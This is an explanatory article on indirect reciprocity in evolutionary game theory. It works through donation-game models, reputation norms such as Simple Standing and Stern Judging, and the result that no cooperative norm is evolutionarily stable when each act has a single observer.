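# Cooperation through reputation when no norm is evolutionarily stable

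## How can reputation make helping strangers pay?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. People help others because helping gives them a good reputation, which leads third parties to help them. In direct reciprocity, the same two people meet repeatedly and return each other's favours, whereas in indirect reciprocity the helper and the recipient may never meet again. The biologist Richard Alexander, who named the idea, argued that human moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. Theorists study it with evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of populations in which more successful strategies spread through reproduction or imitation.

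Much of that work looks for rules of judging and helping that can last once everybody follows them. Whether such rules exist depends on how much people agree about one another. In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) used a simple model to prove that if each act has only one observer, no norm of helping the good and refusing the bad is evolutionarily stable, though they added that this does not rule out cooperation.

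### The donation game

In a donation game, a donor can give up c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Helping is called "cooperation" and doing nothing is called "defection". If b is 5 and c is 1, a person who plays once in each role earns 4 when everyone helps and 0 when no one does. But a lone defector among helpers earns 5, and in any single game the donor does better by refusing, because helping takes 1 from the donor and the recipient gives nothing back.

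Theorists model the game over many rounds, drawing a new random pair from a large population each time. The donor will rarely meet the same recipient again with the roles reversed, so any return on the 1 point has to come from somebody else. Reputation can give that person a reason to favour the donor over people who never give. In the basic model, a reputation is either good or bad.

Everyone follows a norm, which the literature also calls a strategy. It has two parts. The action rule, P, sets the probability that a donor helps a recipient whom the donor regards as good, and the probability that the donor helps one regarded as bad. The assessment rule, R, sets the probability that an observer will regard a donor as good after seeing what the donor did. Conditional cooperation is the action rule P(good) = 1 and P(bad) = 0. Donors who follow the strategy ALLC help everybody, and those who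 follow ALLD help nobody. The assessment rule of a first-order norm uses only the donor's act. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's own earlier reputation.

These opinions form a grid called the image matrix. Each row holds one person's opinions of everybody else, and each column holds everybody's opinions of one person. If Alice thinks Bob is bad and Charlie thinks Bob is good, Bob's column contains both a bad entry and a good one. After a game, the people who saw it update their entries in the donor's column, but the recipient's column doesn't change.

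Observers also make mistakes. With probability μ, an observer assigns the opposite of the reputation that the assessment rule prescribes, so the effective rule is

R̃ = (1 − μ)R + μ(1 − R).

With μ = 0.02, an act that should earn a good reputation does so 98% of the time, and an act that should earn a bad one still earns a good one 2% of the time. Because of these errors, the long-run pattern of opinions doesn't depend on the opinions people started with. The errors also give some people bad reputations even when everyone behaves perfectly, and whether a norm lasts can depend on how others treat those people. Some theorists add implementation errors, in which a donor means to help but fails, perhaps for lack of resources, and perception errors, in which an observer sees a refusal as help.

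### Image Scoring and the price of refusing a defector

Early work favoured a simple norm, Image Scoring. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player a publicly known score that rose by one each time the player helped and fell by one each time the player refused. A player with threshold k helped anyone whose score was at least k. They simulated 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1, ran 125 games per generation, and gave higher earners more offspring. The players started with a random mix of thresholds, but by generation 166 they all had k = 0 and helped anyone whose score was not negative.

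In the two-valued version, an observer regards anyone who helps as good and anyone who refuses as bad. Suppose that everyone agrees on reputations and that Bob has just refused to help somebody. Alice, who has a good reputation, now meets Bob as his donor while Charlie watches. She follows the action rule and refuses, which saves her 1 point. But Charlie sees only that she refused, so he regards her as bad and turns her down when she next needs help, leaving her with 0. If she had broken the norm and helped Bob, she would have given up 1 point but later received 5, for a net gain of 4.

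Alice therefore has good reason to help Bob, and so does everyone else. But if everyone helps Bob, his bad name does him no harm, and neither he nor anybody else has a reason to help in the first place. Nowak and Sigmund saw this difficulty and wrote that a player who punishes low scorers by refusing to help them "pays for this by having his own score reduced".

Errors make this worse, because a donor who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too. Let h be the share of people with a good reputation and μ the probability that a judgement is wrong. Under Image Scoring, a donor helps exactly when the recipient has a good reputation, so in the long run h = h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ. The only solution is h = 1/2 for any μ > 0. Even an error rate of one in a million would eventually leave half the population with a bad reputation and half of all recipients without help.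 *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) showed that Image Scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when there are errors.

### How second-order norms repair it

Charlie can solve this problem by asking whom Alice refused. The economist Robert Sugden described a rule like this in 1986 and called it "standing". As Milinski explains in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (2016), everybody starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help a recipient who is in good standing. Refusing anyone else does not lower the refuser's standing.

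The table compares Image Scoring with three norms that make allowance for such refusals. Each entry is an observer's new opinion of the donor if there are no errors.

| Norm | Donor helped a good recipient | Donor refused a good recipient | Donor helped a bad recipient | Donor refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing (L3) | good | bad | good | good |
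| Stern Judging (L6) | good | bad | bad | good |
| L1 | good | bad | good | good if the donor was good before, otherwise bad |

Followers of Image Scoring, Simple Standing and Stern Judging all help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Under L1, a third-order norm, donors with a bad reputation act differently. They cannot regain a good reputation by refusing a bad recipient, so they help every recipient.

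In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculated the value of a good reputation under a second-order norm with conditional cooperation. If everyone agrees on reputations, the value is exactly b, the benefit of being helped. A reputation lasts until its owner next acts as a donor. Because a player is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient in each game, the owner will be a recipient once before then, on average, and a good reputation secures b on that occasion.

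Helping pays, then, if

[R̃(help) − R̃(refuse)] × b > c,

and refusing pays if the left side is smaller than c. With μ = 0.02, helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good name from 2% to 98% under all three of these norms. That is worth 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points, for a cost of 1. The difference lies in the treatment of Bob. Under Image Scoring, helping him is worth the same 4.8 points, so refusing him is a blunder. Under Simple Standing it is worth nothing, since Alice's reputation comes out the same either way, and she does best to save her point. Under Stern Judging, helping Bob would cost Alice the point and another 4.8 in lost reputation. A self-interested Alice now does what conditional cooperation requires of her, and Bob's bad name costs him something.

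### What "evolutionarily stable" means

A norm is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, once everybody follows it, no rare mutant can invade. A mutant is anyone who follows a different strategy, whether by birth or by choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* trace the definition to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 paper "The Logic of Animal Conflict".

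Write π(x, y) for what a player of strategy x earns against players of strategy y. In the classical definition, s is an ESS if, for every other strategy s′, either

- π(s, s) > π(s′, s), or
- π(s, s) = π(s′, s) and π(s, s′) > π(s′, s′).

Under the second line, residents that tie with mutants can still win because of the rare encounters between mutants. Studies of indirect reciprocity with errors usually use a stricter condition. Glynatsi and colleagues, for example, require the strict inequality in the first line to hold against every mutant.

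Neutral stability is weaker. No mutant earns more than the residents, but some mutant earns exactly as much. Selection does not remove such a mutant, so its numbers drift by chance and may become large. This is called neutral invasion, and it can lead to the collapse of cooperation. When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation to their simulation, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. In a population of discriminating players without defectors, everyone's score is good, so an ALLC player acts as the others do and earns the same. ALLC players spread by drift until there were enough of them for defectors to exploit. Defectors then took over until discriminating players drove them out again.

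Assessment errors can break such a tie because they give some recipients bad reputations, and ALLC players help those recipients while conditional cooperators refuse. The next table gives average earnings for one turn as donor plus one as recipient, calculated from the equations of Glynatsi and colleagues with b = 5, c = 1, μ = 0.02 and everyone agreeing about reputations.

| Norm of the residents | Resident earns | Lone ALLC mutant earns | Lone ALLD mutant earns |
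|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 2.00 | 3.90 | 0.10 |
| Simple Standing (L3) | 3.92 | 3.90 | 0.20 |
| Stern Judging (L6) | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.20 |
| L1 | 3.92 | 3.90 | 0.20 |

Among followers of Image Scoring, a lone player who always cooperates (ALLC) earns nearly twice as much as everybody else. Among followers of Simple Standing, the same player earns 0.02 less than the others, because it also helps the 2% of people who have a bad reputation at any moment. The gap is wider under Stern Judging, because observers also assign a bad reputation to anyone who helps people with bad reputations. Glynatsi and colleagues found the same contrast when they averaged over all 15 alternative action rules. Simple Standing and Stern Judging nevertheless have the same stability condition. If assessment errors are the only errors, it is b/c > 1/(1 − 2μ), which holds for any μ below 0.4 when b = 5 and c =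 1.

A theorist can also design a norm under which helping and refusing yield the same average payoff. Under Generous Scoring, help always earns a good reputation, and a refusal earns one with probability 1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b], about 0.79 in the running example. The average loss from a damaged reputation then equals the point that a refusal saves, so every mutant earns the same as the residents. Nobody gains by deviating, which makes the norm a Nash equilibrium, but it is not an ESS because mutants can drift in.

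Evolutionary stability doesn't show that a strategy is good. Always defecting (ALLD) is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) because when nobody helps anybody, a good reputation brings no benefit, and a lone helper is worse off for helping.

### The leading eight

In the early 2000s Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that keep cooperation stable. With two reputations and two acts, a third-order norm combines one of 16 action rules with one of 256 assessment rules, which gives 4,096 possible norms. The search found eight, the "leading eight", that maintain full cooperation if everyone follows them and that resist free riders (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023, *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*). The eight include L1, Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

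Under all eight norms, good donors help good recipients. Any donor who does so has a good reputation afterwards, even if it was bad before, and any donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good. The norms differ in whether the donor is considered good or bad in three other cases: when a good donor helps a bad recipient, when a bad donor helps a bad recipient, and when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient. Two possible judgements in each of three cases give eight norms.

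Murase and Hilbe (2023) confirmed in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* that the leading eight are stable for any b > c when errors are rare. They also identified a "secondary sixteen", under which a donor with a bad name regains a good one by refusing to help a good recipient. These norms are stable only if b > 2c. Refusing saves the donor c, so losing a good name hurts less, and b has to be larger to make up for it.

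Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 participants in Japan to rate donors from 0 to 100. Participants rated donors who had refused a good recipient lower than donors who had refused a bad one, as second-order norms require. Earlier evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, donors were no more or less likely to help a defector when they could also see how the defector's past recipients had behaved.

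### Who sees an act

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone has the same opinion of any given person. Schmid and colleagues note that this agreement arises naturally when a central authority makes all the assessments. Most communities have no such authority, and theorists have since studied what happens when people form their own opinions. They distinguish the settings by who sees an act, and the differences are easy to state using the image matrix.

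Ohtsuki and Iwasa use **public assessment**, in which everyone learns of Alice's act and adopts the same verdict on it. Her whole column therefore changes at once to the same value. If the verdict is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake.

**Simultaneous observation** is a form of private assessment, in which people hold their own opinions and can disagree. Each person sees Alice's act with some probability q and judges it separately, so several entries in her column may change at once, possibly in different directions. Observers may judge her differently because one makes an error that another avoids, or because they agree about what she did but disagree about Bob. If Alice refuses to help Bob, a follower of Stern Judging will consider her good if they think Bob is bad, and bad if they think Bob is good.

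**Solitary observation** is private assessment with exactly one randomly chosen observer per act. When Alice acts, only one entry in her column changes. Charlie's and Dana's opinions of her therefore always rest on different acts, each seen by only one of them. Murase and Hilbe treat this setting as the limit of simultaneous observation in which q shrinks towards 1/N, where N is the population size. Opinions become statistically independent, so knowing what Charlie thinks of Alice doesn't help predict what Dana thinks of her.

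## Why is no cooperative norm stable when each act has a single observer?

Murase and Hilbe found that when people form opinions independently, a lone mutant can maximize its payoff by either helping everybody or helping nobody, whatever second-order norm the rest of the population follows. Conditional cooperators, who help some people and refuse others, therefore earn at most as much as the better of these two mutants.

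The assumption that each act has a single observer is less artificial than it sounds. Murase and Hilbe describe an equivalent model in which everyone plays with everyone else, and each person then judges each of the others on one randomly chosen act. Two people judging the same person will therefore usually be judging different acts.

### The share of good opinions

Let h be the chance that a randomly chosen person regards another as good. When everyone follows the same norm, h settles at a value that depends only on the norm and the error rate. To find it, suppose that Alice is Bob's donor and Charlie watches. Each independently regards Bob as good with probability h, so both regard him as good with probability h² and both regard him as bad with probability (1 − h)². The chance that only Alice regards him as good is h(1 − h), and the chance that only Charlie does is the same.

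Once h has settled, the chance that Charlie comes away with a good opinion of Alice must itself equal h:

h = h² R_P(good, good) + h(1 − h)[R_P(good, bad) + R_P(bad, good)] + (1 − h)² R_P(bad, bad).

Here R_P(X, Y) is the chance that Charlie regards Alice as good after the game, if her opinion of Bob was X and his was Y. It combines her action rule with his assessment rule:

R_P(X, Y) = P(X) R̃(Y, help) + [1 − P(X)] R̃(Y, refuse).

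R̃(Y, help) is the chance, errors included, that an observer approves of a donor who helped someone the observer regards as Y.

Under Simple Standing with an error rate of 0.02, Charlie regards Alice as good 98% of the time in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Alice regards Bob as bad but Charlie regards him as good. Alice refuses to help Bob, so Charlie regards her as good only 2% of the time. The equation becomes h = 0.98 − 0.96h(1 − h), and its only solution between 0 and 1 is h = 0.875.

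If everyone agreed about reputations, h would be 0.98, so disagreement accounts for most of the bad opinions. When a follower of Simple Standing refuses to help someone they regard as bad, seven times out of eight the observer regards the recipient as good and so judges the donor bad. As a result, even if observers misjudge only one act in ten thousand, about 1% of opinions are bad, a hundred times the error rate.

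### What a mutant gets back for helping

Now suppose that Alice is the only mutant. Let p be the share of her recipients that she helps. She may choose them by her opinion of them, by some elaborate rule of her own or by tossing a coin. Charlie's opinion of Bob is independent of all of these, so he regards Bob as good with probability h whether Alice helps or refuses. One mutant in a large population doesn't change h either. The chance H that a resident regards Alice as good is therefore

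H = p[h R̃(good, help) + (1 − h) R̃(bad, help)] + (1 − p)[h R̃(good, refuse) + (1 − h) R̃(bad, refuse)].

The only term in this equation that depends on Alice is p. Among followers of Simple Standing, each act of help gives her a 0.98 chance of a good opinion. A refusal gives her a 0.02 chance if the observer regards the recipient as good and a 0.98 chance otherwise, which averages 0.875 × 0.02 + 0.125 × 0.98 = 0.14. So H = 0.14 + 0.84p.

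Residents help Alice with probability P(good) if they regard her as good and P(bad) if they don't. The share of residents who help her is then also a linear function of p:

help received = P_b p + P_0.

The slope is

P_b = [P(good) − P(bad)] × {h[R̃(good, help) − R̃(good, refuse)] + (1 − h)[R̃(bad, help) − R̃(bad, refuse)]}.

The first factor, in square brackets, is the extra help that a good reputation brings. The factor in braces is how much helping raises the donor's chance of a good reputation, averaged over the observer's possible opinions of the recipient. The intercept P_0 is the help a person receives if they never help anyone. With conditional cooperation the first factor is 1, so for Simple Standing P_b = 0.84 and P_0 = 0.14.

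### Why the best reply is all or nothing

Alice receives b each time somebody helps her and pays c each time she helps. For one turn in each role, her average payoff is

b(P_b p + P_0) − cp = (bP_b − c)p + bP_0.

This is a straight line when plotted against p. If bP_b is greater than c, the line rises and she does best at p = 1, which is ALLC. If bP_b is less than c, it falls and she does best at p = 0, which is ALLD. If the two are equal, as under Generous Scoring, the line is flat and any mutant can drift in.

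Assessment errors keep h strictly between 0 and 1, so conditional cooperators always help some recipients and refuse others. With b = 5 and c = 1, a player among followers of Simple Standing who helps a fraction p of recipients earns 0.7 + 3.2p. The residents help 87.5% of recipients and earn 3.5, while an ALLC mutant, who helps everyone, earns 3.9 and an ALLD mutant, who helps no one, earns 0.7. ALLC can therefore invade, but ALLD cannot. If b were less than about 1.19 times c, payoff would fall as p rises, and ALLD could invade instead.

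Murase and Hilbe describe the result in terms of two kinds of free rider. ALLD players take help and give none. ALLC players are "second-order" free riders, who help but leave it to others to refuse people with bad reputations. When players form their opinions independently, no norm can exclude both.

The table gives results for four norms, calculated from Murase and Hilbe's equations with b = 5, c = 1 and an error rate of 0.02. The fourth is Shunning, under which a donor earns a good reputation only by helping a good recipient.

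| Norm of the residents | h | P_b | P_0 | Resident earns | Lone ALLC mutant earns | Lone ALLD mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing (L3) | 0.875 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 0.70 |
| Stern Judging (L6) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Image Scoring | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 3.90 | 0.10 |
| Shunning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.80 | 0.10 |

In every row, the residents' payoff is between those of the two mutants, as it must be if all three payoffs lie on one line. Image Scoring's payoffs are the same as under public assessment because its followers ignore the recipient's reputation when they judge a donor, so they can't disagree about whether a refusal was justified.

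Stern Judging suffers most from the loss of agreement. Its followers earn 2.00 here, against 3.92 when everyone agrees on reputations. When opinions are independent, the observer approves of Alice's act if the two of them hold the same view of Bob and disapproves if they don't. That lowers h to one half and makes a donor's reputation random. Helping improves Alice's reputation in half of all cases and damages it equally in the other half, so P_b is zero. Helping lowers her payoff by one point and on average brings nothing back, so ALLD is the best reply however large b is.

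### What Alice can't know about Charlie

Each of Alice's acts changes only Charlie's opinion of her, but on average he will be her donor once before he next sees her act. His good opinion is therefore worth b to her, just as a good public reputation is.

Suppose everyone else follows Simple Standing. If Alice always agreed with Charlie, she would be in the same position as under public assessment, and conditional cooperation would be her best strategy.

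If their opinions are instead independent, Alice no longer knows what Charlie thinks of Bob. Helping Bob is still worth 4.8 points if Charlie regards him as good and nothing otherwise. The chance that Charlie regards Bob as good is 87.5%, whatever Alice thinks of Bob. Helping is therefore worth 0.875 × 4.8 = 4.2 points on average, so she should help even if she regards Bob as bad.

If Alice knew Charlie's opinion of Bob, she could help when Charlie regards Bob as good, save her point when he doesn't, and earn 4.025, more than the 3.9 that ALLC earns. She can't get this gain by acting on her own opinion, because it is independent of Charlie's. Conditional cooperation can benefit the donor only if helping is worth more than c towards people the donor regards as good and less than c towards people the donor regards as bad. When opinions are independent, helping is worth the same towards both.

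### Mutants who help at random

The argument so far concerns a single rare mutant. ALLC players who invade followers of Simple Standing lose their advantage as they become more common. But Murase and Hilbe use a second argument to show that no norm can stop every mutant at an early stage.

Suppose Alice is an ordinary resident who helps people she regards as good and refuses the rest. Charlie, who observes her, can't see her opinions, which are independent of his own. To him she seems to help 87.5% of recipients at random. A mutant who ignores reputations and helps each recipient with probability 0.875 looks the same to him. Residents therefore give the mutant a good reputation as often as they give one another, and help it at the same rate.

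This stays true however many random helpers there are. They and the residents have equally good reputations on average, so h does not change as the mix changes. Everybody gives and receives help 87.5% of the time and earns 3.5. In simulations with 100 players, Murase and Hilbe found equal payoffs for the two groups whatever their sizes. Selection can't remove the random helpers, and their numbers drift.

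Drift matters here because only the residents respond to reputation. A donor gives up 1 point for each act of help and gets back 4.2x points on average, where x is the residents' share of the population. Once x falls below about 0.24, donors give up more than they get back. A defector who appears at that stage earns more than everyone else, even though nobody was at a disadvantage while x was falling.

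When Murase and Hilbe repeated the simulation with every act visible to everyone, the random helpers earned less than the residents. A resident who refuses to help Bob has usually seen the same acts by Bob as the observers have, so the observers tend to agree that he deserved it. Random helpers refuse people regardless of their reputations, and most of the people they refuse have good ones.

### Simulations and more complex norms

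Murase and Hilbe also checked the linear relation between help given and help received, which the equations predict for very large populations. They simulated 99 residents and one mutant, with an error rate of 0.02, for each of the four norms in the table. Some mutants helped at random, at rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, while others followed a different second-order norm. The simulation ran for 100,000 games to let opinions settle, then for another million. The results fell on the predicted lines for both kinds of mutant.

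Allowing more than two reputations doesn't make a cooperative norm stable. With M possible reputations, the share h becomes a list of M shares, one for each reputation. The assessment rule becomes two tables, one giving the chance of each new reputation after help and the other after refusal. Alice's payoff is still a straight line in p, and its slope is b times the extra help she can expect from having helped, minus c. The same reasoning applies to reputations on an integer or continuous scale. Murase and Hilbe simulated two norms with three reputations that are cooperative and evolutionarily stable under public assessment, and again found straight-line payoffs.

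Under a third-order norm, Charlie's new opinion of Alice depends partly on his old one, so H appears on both sides of the equation. Help received may then not rise linearly with help given, so an intermediate p could in principle be best. But a conditional cooperator still can't do better than a random helper with the same p, because observers with independent opinions can't tell them apart. The second argument therefore covers norms of any order, and Murase and Hilbe conclude that none of them is evolutionarily stable.

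They draw the same conclusion about "dual" updates, which Murase and Hilbe had analysed in their 2023 paper. Under these norms, observers re-judge the recipient as well as the donor. The conclusion is correct if opinions are independent, but having one observer per act may no longer be enough to keep them independent. Suppose Charlie is the only observer, and he thinks well of anybody he sees receiving help. If Alice helps Bob because she regards him as good, Charlie will now regard Bob as good too, so he has in effect copied Alice's opinion.

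Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues have since studied norms of this kind under private assessment and found that re-judging recipients brings people's opinions closer together and makes cooperation easier to sustain (Kobe University, 2026). They searched more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable, all of which included some re-judging of recipients. This is consistent with the proof because opinions under these norms are partly shared. Whether opinions are independent can therefore depend on the norm as well as on the number of observers.

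### Stable rules in a world without errors

An earlier search seems at first to contradict the proof. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, compared 258 strategies under private assessment: ALLC, ALLD and 256 strategies that pair conditional cooperation with different assessment rules of up to third order. Their equations assume a very large population with few observers per act, and they checked the equations against simulations with 100 people and one observer per act. When there were no errors, they classed 15 cooperative strategies and 38 defecting ones as evolutionarily stable.

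The 15 differ in how they deal with a lone defector, and so in how large b has to be, as Perret and colleagues set out:

- Four, including Simple Standing, are stable whenever b > c. Anyone who refuses a good recipient gets a bad reputation, so residents never help a defector.
- Seven need b to be at least 2c. A donor with a bad reputation regains a good one by refusing a good recipient, so a defector's reputation alternates and residents help half the time.
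- Four need b/c to exceed 1/(1 − h₀), where h₀ is the share of good opinions at the start. Defectors more or less keep the reputation they began with. If 90% of opinions were good at the start, b has to be more than 10 times c.

Under all 15, a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. Stern Judging fails this test.

Errors in acting and judging made all 15 cooperative strategies unstable, along with every defecting strategy except ALLD. With errors, players who shared a cooperative strategy helped one another less, and under some of these strategies they helped a mutant more than one another.

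Murase and Hilbe's straight line explains the difference. Without errors, followers of Simple Standing all come to regard one another as good and help everyone they meet. This puts them at p = 1, the same end of the line as ALLC, so an ALLC mutant earns exactly what they do. Perret and colleagues count this tie as successful resistance, because a mutant can't spread by drift in an infinitely large population. Murase and Hilbe count it as neutral invasion. Any amount of error lowers the residents' p below 1, and the tie becomes a loss. Even though Perret and colleagues counted every tie in the residents' favor, they still found that, with errors, for each conditional strategy they tested, some mutant earned strictly more.

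They also caution that a strategy can be common without being stable in a finite population with weak selection, whereas an ESS analysis treats any advantage, however small, as enough for invasion. At b/c = 20, one of the 15 did better against most mutants than ALLD did, even with errors. Under this odd rule, donors with a good reputation keep it whatever they do, and donors with a bad one can recover only by refusing to help a bad recipient.

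### The limits of the proof

Murase and Hilbe's arguments apply when the population contains at most two strategies, as it will if mutations are rare enough for each mutant to spread or disappear before the next arrives. The restriction matters because both arguments assume that everyone has the same average reputation. A lone mutant is too rare to affect this, and random helpers have the same average reputation as the residents. But if defectors are common and most people think badly of them, then anyone Alice regards as bad is more likely than average to be a defector, and Charlie is more likely to regard that person as bad too. Alice can now infer something about Charlie's opinion from her own, even though they have never watched the same act. A lasting mixture of strategies might therefore support cooperation where no single norm can, and Murase and Hilbe leave open whether it does.

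The proof also assumes a large population without structure, in which anyone may be anyone else's donor, recipient or observer. Donors can only help or do nothing, even in the version with finely graded reputations. Murase and Hilbe suggest that cooperation might evolve when people form their opinions independently if the population were divided into groups, and they recommend studying models in which donors can punish or vary how much they give.

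## How can cooperation persist without a stable norm?

Murase and Hilbe prove that when everyone in a population follows the same norm, some mutant can always enter because it earns at least as much as the residents. The proof does not cover what happens next. A mutant that earns the same as the residents may take a long time to spread, and one that earns more may lose its advantage as it becomes common, leaving a mixture in which most people still get help. Cooperation can also break down and come back. Glynatsi and colleagues' work on public assessment also considers only one resident norm and one rare mutant, leaving populations with several norms for later study.

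### When every strategy earns the same

Under Generous Scoring, observers forgive just enough refusals that the return from helping exactly equals its cost. When b = 5, c = 1 and the error rate is 0.02, they forgive about 79% of refusals. Once errors are included, a donor gets a good reputation 98% of the time after helping and 78% of the time after refusing.

The share of good opinions then satisfies h = 0.98h + 0.78(1 − h), so h = 0.975. Followers of Generous Scoring therefore give and receive help 97.5% of the time. A lone ALLC mutant receives help 98% of the time but always gives it, while a lone ALLD mutant receives help 78% of the time but never gives it. All three strategies get a payoff of 3.9. As under Image Scoring, observers ignore the recipient's reputation, so these figures are the same under solitary observation, simultaneous observation and public assessment.

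In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) proved that Generous Scoring is a Nash equilibrium against every possible mutant, including mutants that remember everything they have seen. In their model everyone watches every game but may misread what a player did, so observation is simultaneous and opinions are private. They also worked out how likely two people must be to meet again for reciprocity to support cooperation. If people respond only to how others have treated them personally, the probability has to be at least c/b, or 0.2 here. With Generous Scoring in a population of n people who misread acts with probability ε, it only has to reach

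c / {b + (n − 2)[(1 − 2ε)b − c]}.

For 50 people and ε = 0.02, that is about 0.005. People who will almost certainly never meet again can therefore cooperate in equilibrium. According to Schmid and colleagues, they also don't need to calculate the right rate of forgiveness. Players in their simulations arrived at similar strategies by trying things out and copying successful neighbours.

This kind of equilibrium also exists outside the donation game. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* that full cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium in every two-person social dilemma, again with private opinions. Under their strategies, a player who deviates also gets the same payoff whatever they do. To achieve this in games where the value of one person's cooperation depends on what the other person does, a player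 must also know how the other side acted in the game being judged.

Generous Scoring still isn't an ESS, because defectors gain an advantage if ALLC mutants drift in. Suppose ALLC players come to make up 10% of the population. They help regardless of reputation, so a good reputation now influences only nine potential donors in ten. A player who helps still gives up 1 point but gets back only 0.9. An ALLD player then earns 0.1 more than an ALLC player, and nearly that much more than a follower of Generous Scoring. Drift can also make the population more resistant to defectors. If everyone forgave 75% of refusals instead of 79%, helping would bring back 0.96 × 0.25 × 5 = 1.2 points, and defectors would do worse than everyone else. But when everybody earns the same, selection doesn't hold the forgiveness rate at either value.

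### A balance between Simple Standing and ALLC

Under Simple Standing with solitary observation, the first ALLC mutants earn 3.9 to the residents' 3.5, but their advantage shrinks as they spread. Only followers of the norm act on reputations, so a bad reputation does less harm as their share falls, while followers still gain by refusing to help some people. Eventually the two strategies earn the same. If ALLC became more common still, followers of Simple Standing would earn more and their share would recover.

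Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, found this coexistence in simulations of 100 players. Each simulation included ALLC, ALLD and one norm of conditional cooperation. Each player saw any given game with probability 0.01, so an act had about one observer on average and opinions were close to independent. With b = 3 and c = 1, 3% of intended help failed and 3% of judgements were reversed. After each generation of 100,000 games, players compared earnings with a randomly chosen player and were more likely to copy someone who had earned more. One player in a thousand switched to a random strategy.

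When everyone started out following Simple Standing, cooperation survived for 100 generations in 77 of 100 runs, with help given about 93% of the time. Under Stern Judging, it survived in 9 runs. Staying was the most durable norm, with cooperation surviving in 97 runs. Under Staying, an observer who regards the recipient as bad leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. When everyone held the same opinions, all three norms survived in every run.

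In later work, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai replaced the simulation with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. They report that private assessment leads to a "mixed ESS", a combination of strategies that returns to its original proportions after a small disturbance. Its level of cooperation depends on the ratio of cost to benefit. Murase and Hilbe point out that the studies of Simple Standing and ALLC under solitary observation tested the mixture only against ALLD, and that a wider range of mutants might destabilize it.

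The straight-line payoff formula seems at first to imply that a mixture of Simple Standing and ALLC can't keep out ALLD. Followers of Simple Standing help some people, and ALLC players help everyone. If payoff is a straight line in the share of people helped, and both strategies earn the same, then the line is flat and ALLD would earn the same too. With b = 5, c = 1 and an error rate of 0.02, the two strategies earn the same when about 21% of the population follows Simple Standing.

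The formula is slightly inaccurate here, however, because it assumes that everyone has the same average reputation. In the mixture, followers of Simple Standing have a good reputation with 95.7% of observers on average, and ALLC players with 98%. The table gives the payoffs calculated with this difference included, assuming a very large population, solitary observation and no errors except in assessment.

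| Share following Simple Standing (the rest play ALLC) | Simple Standing earns | ALLC earns | A lone ALLD mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.500 | 3.900 | 0.700 |
| 30% | 3.959 | 3.970 | 3.570 |
| 21.4% | 3.979 | 3.979 | 3.975 |
| 15% | 3.992 | 3.985 | 4.282 |

When the other two strategies are in balance, unconditional defectors (ALLD) earn about 0.004 less than either. The mixture therefore resists defectors, as Okada and colleagues' replicator analysis implies, but only by this small margin.

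The small advantage arises because, in a mixture, Alice's opinion of Bob tells her a little about Charlie's. If she regards Bob as bad, he is more likely than average to be a follower of Simple Standing, whose reputations are slightly worse. Refusing Bob is then slightly less risky than refusing a person chosen at random. At the balance, helping someone she regards as bad brings back exactly 1 point on average, and helping someone she regards as good brings back 1.004. Defectors lose the difference each time they refuse a person with a good name. In general, ALLC's lead over ALLD at the balance is

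bx(1 − 2μ)V / (1 − h),

where x is the share of people following Simple Standing and V is the variance in reputation between players, here about 0.00009. If everyone had the same average reputation, V would be zero and so would the lead.

By the same equations, a player who helps a random 97.5% of recipients earns about 0.0001 less than the residents, so the mixture also resists random helpers, though by an even smaller margin. If nobody ever helps or refuses by accident or misreads an act, however, a mutant who permanently stops helping anyone they have seen refuse would earn about 0.003 more than everyone else, and the mixture would not resist it. ALLC players never refuse anyone, so this mutant would eventually refuse exactly the followers of Simple Standing, and helping one of them brings back only 0.985 points.

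While the mixture lasts, people give help in 99.5% of games, compared with 87.5% when everyone follows Simple Standing under solitary observation and 98% when everyone follows it under public assessment. Okada and colleagues also found more cooperation under private monitoring than under public monitoring in their simulations, when b was about twice c or more and mutations were rare. They attribute this to the ALLC players, whom public assessment would have driven out. Earlier work had mostly treated these players as second-order free riders to be excluded.

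### How chance undoes the balance

In the simulations, the cooperative mixtures did not last indefinitely. Okada and colleagues ended each run when the cooperation rate fell below 20% or after 500 generations. Cooperation lasted longest under Staying, followed by Simple Standing and then Image Scoring. The researchers explain that norm followers and ALLC players earn almost the same, so their shares of the population drift.

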